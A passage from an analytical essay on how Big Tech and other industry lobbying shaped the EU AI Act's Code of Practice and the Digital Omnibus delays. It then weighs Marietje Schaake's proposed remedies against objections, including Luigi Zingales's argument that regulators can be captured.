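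Yet he also observes that the final text already reflected the "red lines" of all the key actors, including the companies. He argues that it would not otherwise have been signed and approved within three weeks. The companies had leverage that campaign groups lacked, because a voluntary code that no major company signed would have embarrassed the Commission. Nemitz and Oueslati warned that officials who measured success by signatures were inviting companies to use refusal as leverage. Meta had announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. The Commission had leverage too, since the Act allows it to impose common rules if a code fails. Eventually 26 companies signed, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

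The Code kept some substance even though the companies took part in the process. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicts that the safety chapter will push the leading companies towards measurably safer practices. Schaake drafted that chapter with Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and six vice-chairs, two years after she had written that chief executives should be kept away from AI regulation. CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, said the Code still imposed "a disproportionate burden", according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025), but this is weak evidence because trade associations seldom say they are satisfied.

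In September 2025, she discussed the finished Code in *Unpacking the EU AI Act Code of Practice with Marietje Schaake* (2025), an interview on The AI Policy Podcast about how the Code helps companies show compliance and which risks it addresses. Schaake is one of the few critics of lobbying who have seen it as a drafter, but she cannot freely describe what she saw. According to Peukert, every chair signed a declaration not to reveal details of the drafting before July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval.

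### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, four months after the Code was finished, the Commission proposed amending the Act itself through its Digital Omnibus, which had one part on AI and another on data. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave the AI part final approval in June 2026. That part has been in force since July. It postpones the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products with their own safety laws, the date moves from August 2027 to August 2028. The Omnibus did not suspend the duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

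Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, found that industry complained deregulation was too slow, while digital-rights groups complained it went too far. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and said that Brussels had only gained time.

In *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl try to show where the Commission's proposal came from. For each change, they quote the proposed legal text and then a paper from a company or trade association that had asked for something similar. Many of these papers came from the Commission's own public consultation, and some from the German parliament's lobby register.

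One of their closest matches concerns the public database of high-risk systems. Under the AI Act, a company can avoid most of the duties for a system in a high-risk category if it decides that the system poses no significant risk. Article 49(2) still required the company to enter that system in the database, where outsiders could see that it had claimed the exemption. DigitalEurope, a trade association to which all the Big Tech companies belong, asked the Commission to abolish registration entirely. Dot Europe, another association with Big Tech members, asked only that companies claiming the exemption should not have to register. The Commission proposed to delete Article 49(2), as Dot Europe had asked, and left the rest of the registration system in place.

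The match is exact, but it doesn't prove that Dot Europe caused the deletion. The Commission had promised to cut administrative burdens by at least a quarter, and an official looking for paperwork to remove could have found that paragraph on their own. Associations also ask for so many things that some requests are bound to match what the Commission does. A fair test would count the requests the Commission turned down, but this comparison starts from the changes it made. For example, Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reports that CCIA complained that the Omnibus had neither raised the computing threshold for systemic risk nor fixed the wording on copyright.

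Other matches are looser. In August 2025, Google asked the German government to let companies refuse people's requests for their own data when answering would take disproportionate effort. The Commission instead proposed letting companies refuse when a person "abuses" the right to request it. The two groups concede that insurers, rather than technology companies, seem to have driven the change to the rules on automated decisions, such as loan refusals made without human involvement. Their comparison dates from January 2026, so it covers the Commission's proposal but not the law that Parliament and the Council adopted.

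### Other explanations for the delay

The delay did become law, and the technology companies had asked for one. CCIA and DigitalEurope wanted the Commission to wait until at least 12 months after the relevant technical standards or guidance came out, and Meta wanted to pause implementing the Act. But the standards were late. They turn a legal duty, such as making a system accurate, into something an engineer can test, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the Commission tied the new start dates to the availability of such standards and capped the delay at 16 months. The Commission also blamed member states that had not put the Act into effect. These reasons explain the delay well, but they don't explain the proposal on the database, because a company needs no technical standard to fill in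 a public register.

European leaders had meanwhile come to believe that digital rules slow growth. Mario Draghi, the former European Central Bank head whose 2024 report shaped the Commission's economic plans, wanted to pause the AI Act "until we better understand the drawbacks" (Verfassungsblog, 2026). In *Simplifying AI without reducing protection*, Hahn and Voss (2026), two of Parliament's negotiators, defended their changes as a response to competition. Politicians who believe that the rules slow growth would have wanted a looser law even without lobbying.

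Schaake thinks such beliefs make lobbying more effective. In *Europe Is Fighting the Wrong Tech Battle* (Social Europe, 2025), published seven months before the Omnibus, she and Max von Thun wrote that the "fixation on deregulation" left EU policymaking increasingly vulnerable to powerful corporate interests. They predicted that simplifying the rules would help the technology giants more than start-ups. Schaake does not appear to have published any comment on the Omnibus itself.

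The US government also pressed for weaker rules. Vice-President Vance warned Europeans in February 2025 against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that spring the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter objecting to the Code. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, made the bluntest threat when he linked relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in Europe's digital rules. But he did so five days after the Commission had published the Omnibus, too late to explain the proposal. ECFR's *Thrown under the omnibus* argues that the package will leave the EU less able to resist such demands.

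Some of the hardest lobbying for a delay came from European industry. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, asked for a two-year pause. *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* (Jahangir, 2025) also describes calls from both European and American firms to "stop the clock". Roland Busch, the head of Siemens, thought a pause did not go far enough and wanted the law revised. The high-risk rules matter to manufacturers because many of them put AI into machines and other regulated products.

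This fits poorly with an account centred on Silicon Valley. The duties for general-purpose models, which are aimed most directly at OpenAI and Google, were already in force and stayed in force, while Siemens and its peers gained up to 16 more months to comply. That is hard to reconcile with what Agustín Reyna, the head of the consumer organisation BEUC, told Euronews, which was that the Omnibus was deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". The broader claim that large European and American companies helped to soften the Act is easier to defend. But part of the explanation is then that governments were looking after their own industries, as they often do, and ministers have defended that openly.

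The American companies have a more direct interest in the data half of the Omnibus, which was still under negotiation in October 2026. That month, the national governments agreed on a position that would free up personal data for AI training (Rudl 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, in German). A week later, Duffy (2026), in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, described a massive lobbying campaign by Big Tech, supported by Germany and Ireland. Meta has also been seeking new allies in Parliament. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl counted 38 meetings between Meta and members of far-right groups from the 2024 election to January 2026, compared with one in the entire previous term. The groups' election gains and stricter rules on publishing meetings probably explain part of that rise.

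## Schaake's remedies and the objections to them

Most of Schaake's remedies would make governments harder to persuade, and few would restrict the companies that lobby them. Futurepolis' *A complete(-ish) guide to keeping Big Tech in check* lists eleven main recommendations from *The Tech Coup*. Several have little to do with lobbying, such as a ban on commercial spyware, an arbitration court for cyberattacks between countries, and a "public stack" of digital services that technology firms would not own. She would be happy to see the largest companies broken up but doesn't call for it, because competition law already allows it. The proposals most relevant to industry influence concern expertise, disclosure, government contracts and how legislators write laws.

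### Expertise for lawmakers

Schaake wants parliaments to have a technology service modelled on the legal service most of them already run. A member working on a health or education bill could then ask the service's staff what a system does instead of asking the company that sells it. She told Stanford HAI that this would "go a long way toward reducing lobbyists' effectiveness". She thinks one specialist committee would not be enough, because technology affects nearly everything parliaments legislate on.

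Schaake would revive the US Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote studies for Congress from the 1970s until it lost its funding in 1995. The European Parliament has had a similar technology-assessment panel since 1987, and the Rathenau Institute has advised the Dutch parliament since 1986. Both were operating while, by her account, lobbyists were framing the debate, so such a body is clearly not enough by itself. But they mainly produce long studies, whereas a legal service comments on the wording of bills. An adviser who can tell a negotiator overnight what an amendment would do may be more useful than a report.

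Staffing the service would be difficult. Schaake acknowledged to Hendrix that the EU's AI Office was struggling to find people with the right skills and pay them enough. Some of the service's recruits would hope to work for an AI company later, which might make them cautious. The comparison with lawyers is also limited, because a lawyer can read the statute, while a technologist asked about an unreleased model often has only what its developer chooses to disclose. Independent experts can also come under pressure, as those who wrote the Code of Practice did when they needed companies to sign it. Still, the proposal would cost little, and it addresses the companies' best argument for access, which is their knowledge.

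### Disclosure and access to data

Schaake would outlaw covert investment in technology firms, for example through shell companies. According to Kolbe-Guyot, in *Book Review*, she would also require disclosure of investors' names and the projects they bid for, so that authorities and journalists could examine them. A council considering a data centre would then know whether it was negotiating with Amazon or with a small developer. In her 2025 paper for the Dutch Senate, Schaake wrote that companies also hide behind other names when they buy up green energy.

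Companies have a commercial reason for secrecy, since a landowner who learns that Google is the buyer will ask for a higher price. That could justify hiding the company's name until the price is agreed, but hardly while elected councillors are deciding on a permit. Schaake would also make companies publish the environmental impact of their projects. Since 2024 the EU has required larger data centres to report their energy and water use to a European database. But the EU publishes only aggregate figures, and a council needs the figures for a particular site before anyone builds on it.

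Schaake also wants independent researchers to have access to company data and AI models, so that lawmakers can check what lobbyists tell them. She compares this to airbags, which carmakers cannot certify on their word alone. Zingales, who interviewed her on Capitalisn't, liked the idea but asked how she would reconcile it with privacy. She replied that companies often invoke privacy in their own favour, and asked why data too sensitive for academics pose no privacy problem when the company holds them. Her question exposes an inconsistency, but every additional copy of the data can leak, and users never agreed to the research. EU law now lets vetted researchers request data from the largest online platforms, under conditions meant to limit that risk, but gives them no equally broad right to examine AI models.

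Schaake expects more from what she calls the "public accountability extension". Under it, any transparency or accountability law that binds a government body would also bind a technology company doing that body's work. A journalist who can demand records from a police force could then demand them from the firm that runs its software, and the firm could not refuse simply because the records were commercially sensitive. Officials would also have much less reason to outsource work to avoid answering for it. The Stanford Social Innovation Review considers this her most promising idea.

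The main objection is cost. Large companies can afford a department to answer records requests, but a small supplier may not bid, which would leave governments more dependent on the large ones. Scaling the duties to the size of the company would help, as Schaake suggests for online platforms. Kolbe-Guyot adds that the extension would cover official communications on private messaging platforms. If that includes a chief executive's texts to a minister, the extension is the closest the book comes to a rule on lobbying contacts.

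### Government contracts as leverage

Governments are among the biggest buyers of technology, and Schaake thinks they make too little use of that buying power. She would write transparency and other public-interest conditions into contracts. In the interview with Project Syndicate, she proposed a "three strikes" policy under which software and cybersecurity companies would lose access to government contracts after a few cases of misconduct such as negligence or discrimination. She has since said on her podcast with Radsch that Europe should also set criteria for rescinding existing contracts.

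The interviewer for Futurepolis objected that US federal contracts brought Microsoft about $500 million in the 2023 fiscal year, roughly 0.2% of its revenue, and that the government could hardly manage without many of its services. Schaake answered that governments "can still change the contracts" and that Microsoft, after so many security breaches, would be "very eligible for being struck out". She also proposed model contracts for schools, libraries and public hospitals, which are in no position to negotiate alone.

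Microsoft's revenue that year was about $212 billion, so it earned the equivalent of all those contracts in less than a day. The contract total probably understates federal spending on its products, because agencies buy much of their software through resellers. But even if the true amount were ten times larger, it would be only 2.4% of revenue. Losing that revenue would be a setback for Microsoft, but an agency that lost its email and document systems overnight might be unable to work. Officials and the company both know this, so a threat to exclude Microsoft completely would not be very credible.

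Smaller demands can succeed. After hackers broke into US officials' email in 2023, Microsoft agreed, under government pressure, to give customers security logs that it had previously charged extra for. Schaake's example of successful purchasing policy is the American decision to stop using commercial spyware that threatens national security or human rights. But spyware makers are far more vulnerable to such a policy than Microsoft is, because governments are their main customers. Her three-strikes rule would therefore put pressure on the companies that depend most on public money, while those with the most lobbying power could largely ignore it until governments had alternatives to them. Model contracts look more promising, because they would let thousands of small buyers make the same demand.

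### Broader laws and stronger enforcers

Schaake thinks technology laws describe the technology in too much detail and are out of date by the time they apply. She would have legislators set general principles, such as non-discrimination and transparency, and give enforcers more money and more discretion to decide when a company has broken them. Laws written this way would give lobbyists fewer technical definitions to fight over. Each law would also require its own review, perhaps every four years, to check whether it was hurting small firms or whether large ones were stalling it in court.

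Companies would still fight over what the principles mean, but before the enforcer, where fewer people are watching. This happened with the AI Act, whose general duties for model makers left the detail to the Code of Practice. Regular reviews would also give companies regular chances to weaken the law. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is built on broad principles, yet Schaake calls it "a good law gone bad" because authorities enforce it so poorly. Her example suggests that an authority's funding matters more than whether the law is broad or detailed, since a poorly funded authority will struggle to defend even a broad principle against a company's lawyers.

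For technologies whose risks nobody yet understands, Schaake would go further and apply the precautionary principle, which in EU law lets authorities hold back an innovation while they study it. An expert board would decide which products the principle covered. Zingales objected that nobody knows the long-term effects of new vaccines either, and that Europe, which relies on precaution, has innovated less than the United States, which relies more on suing companies after harm occurs. Schaake replied that a public process decides whether to release vaccines, whereas technology companies decide for themselves. That distinction is fair, but her proposal would give the expert board great power over what companies may sell, and lobbyists would concentrate on the board.

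### How far she goes on lobbying itself

None of these remedies is a lobbying law. Neither Kolbe-Guyot's detailed account of the book's closing chapter nor Futurepolis' list includes a mandatory log of contacts with lobbyists, a waiting period before officials join the industry or a limit on lobbying spending. Schaake's disclosure rule for investors would reveal who owns a company, but not which think tanks it pays. She doesn't appear to have proposed such rules in her columns or interviews either.

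She does see the problems they would address. Her book notes that 75% of the lobbyists newly hired by Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google in 2019 came from congressional offices, other government jobs or political campaigns. After reports that Meta had hired a Republican firm to malign TikTok, she complained in *Meta's moves to malign TikTok reveal common dirty lobbying practices* that very few could compete with what the biggest companies spend on influence, but she did not suggest a cap. Even in her column on keeping chief executives away from AI regulation, which Today in the Markets reposted, she tells lawmakers to listen to the executives but never to take them at their word.

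Her restraint is consistent with her view that lobbyists succeed mainly because lawmakers know too little. If she is right, informing lawmakers better would solve the problem without restricting the right to petition. It would help much less where a company succeeds by threatening to leave, hiring a minister's former colleague or enlisting the White House.

Others want tougher rules. Georg Riekeles of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, told Canadian members of parliament that companies should report their lobbying "project by project, euro by euro" (openparliament.ca). This would break down the single annual total companies now give in the EU register. A company could still misreport how it divided the money, so somebody would have to audit the accounts.

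Vranken goes furthest, calling for the EU to restrict lobbying by Big Tech where the public interest is at stake, as governments did with tobacco. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty obliges its parties to protect health policy from the industry's interests, and its guidelines advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them, and to do so openly. Those rules are based on the view that the industry's interests and public health are irreconcilable. That is hard to say of AI companies, because the same governments want to use their products and their engineers know most about the risks. It would be easier to defend a narrower rule that let officials ask companies for technical evidence in public but kept the companies out of deciding what the law should require.

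Academics who study capture also favour some separation between the industry and the people who advise on regulating it. Wei and colleagues recommend independent research funding, stricter ethics requirements and procedural safeguards, along with the government expertise that Schaake wants.

### Lobbying rules in Brussels and Washington

The EU has done more to expose lobbying than to limit it. Since 2019, the European Parliament has required committee chairs and the members who negotiate a bill to publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists (Transparency International EU, *Explanatory on Methodology and Disclaimer*, 2024). It extended the duty to all members after Qatargate, the December 2022 scandal over allegations that Qatar and Morocco had bribed members and staff. Corporate Europe Observatory (2023) called this promising but wanted stronger checks on what lobbyists declare.

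Compliance is patchy. Transparency International EU's *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in* found that the far-right Patriots for Europe, the third-largest group in Parliament, accounted for only 4% of published meetings. The data do not show whether its members hold fewer meetings or publish fewer of them. Many MEPs also failed to link entries to the lobby register, so a reader may have to guess whom they met. The Good Lobby's *Who is the new EU Parliament meeting* makes the same complaint and adds that the public learns too little about what the meetings covered.

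The European Commission also widened its disclosure rules, which had covered only commissioners, their advisers and the most senior officials, to include lower-ranking managers. In *New data, more corporate access*, Transparency International EU counted 5,813 published meetings in the first months of the new mandate, against 2,183 over a similar period of the previous one. The increase suggests how many meetings the public could not see before, but it doesn't show that lobbying more than doubled.

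Rules on job moves are weaker. In 2023 Parliament decided that former members must wait six months before lobbying their old colleagues. Van Hulten (2023), in *Qatargate reforms*, called the wait "purely symbolic" because a new Parliament spends its first six months dividing up posts. His organisation, Transparency International EU, had been asking for longer waiting periods since at least 2017, when Euronews' *Transparency watchdog tells EU to get tough on lobbying* (2017) reported that it had found dozens of former members working with lobbyists. *Access all areas* (2017), also from Transparency International EU, held up as a model Canada's five-year ban on lobbying by former ministers and members of parliament.

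A longer waiting period helps only if somebody enforces it. Pearson's *Uber lobbying scandal* (2022) recounts how leaked files suggested that Neelie Kroes, a former commissioner, had helped Uber arrange meetings with senior politicians during her 18-month waiting period. Kroes denied having any role at Uber in that time. Waiting periods also do nothing about people who move from industry into politics. Aura Salla, who ran Meta's EU lobbying from 2020 to 2023, is now a member of the European Parliament, which chose her as a lead negotiator on the Digital Omnibus. In its *Call to withdraw European Parliament's Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*, Transparency International EU objected that she would be revising privacy laws she had lobbied on for Meta. Voters elected her, and barring all former lobbyists from office would also exclude campaigners, but Parliament could have given that file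 to somebody else.

On his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring appointees to promise not to lobby the administration for at least two years after they left. The older limits in federal law are shorter for many people. A former senator must wait two years before lobbying Congress, and a former member of the House must wait one.

### Zingales on captured agencies

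Nearly all of Schaake's remedies give more work to public bodies, and Zingales doubts that those bodies can be trusted with it. He told her that a government that controls technology companies also controls their data, and may abuse that control even in a democracy. A majority could declare an unpopular opinion unacceptable speech. He would rather rely on legal liability, which lets people sue companies that harm them, and he blames Section 230, the 1996 US law that shields platforms from many such suits. He said the threat of damages works on broadcasters, citing the voting-machine company Dominion's case against Fox News.

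Schaake replied that rules can restrain governments as well as companies, as data protection law does. She pointed out that technology companies already decide what people may say about Gaza, with little transparency. She was willing to explore liability, but somebody still has to write the rules on when a company is liable.

Zingales then asked what guarantee there was that democratic intervention would make people better off, since elected presidents had held back stem-cell research in the United States. Schaake replied that there was none, but said that when an accountable public institution makes a bad rule, people know how to reverse it democratically, whereas they have no such means of reversing a company's decision.

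He made his sharpest point after Schaake had left the conversation and could not respond. He told his co-host, Bethany McLean, that technocrats who manage innovation will face "an enormous amount of lobbying" and that agencies "can easily be captured", unlike angry parents who see what social media does to their children. Schaake's earlier answer about reversibility works for mistakes that voters can see and want to correct, but capture is harder to see, and the legislators who would have to correct it hear from the same lobbyists. Companies can also use reversibility. The Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties by democratic means before they had applied.

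Her argument still has some force, because courts, journalists and a later parliament can all examine a captured agency, and none of them has the same authority over a company's private decisions. Better disclosure and independent expertise would make capture easier to detect. Those two remedies therefore matter more to her case than greater discretion for regulators, which would strengthen Zingales's objection without them.

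His alternatives also have weaknesses. Judges and juries are probably harder to capture than one agency, because there are so many of them, but legislators decide which cases they may hear. Technology companies have fought to keep Section 230, and in 2025 the European Commission abandoned a proposed AI liability directive that industry groups had opposed. Liability also works better for a defamed company than for a public whose elections have become slightly less fair, because no single person can easily prove that damage. Companies would struggle to buy off parents, but they can more easily imitate a campaign that speaks for ordinary people, as the Google-funded group that claimed to speak for small businesses showed.

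McLean thought Schaake had sounded more open to change from below in conversation than in the book. Schaake urges citizens to press their representatives, especially in the American states, but the Stanford Social Innovation Review found that she offers little advice on how to build the political will for her reforms in a country where people know that officials often vote the way more powerful lobbies want. Limits on lobbying face this difficulty as much as her other proposals do, because many of the legislators who would have to pass them may want to become lobbyists later.
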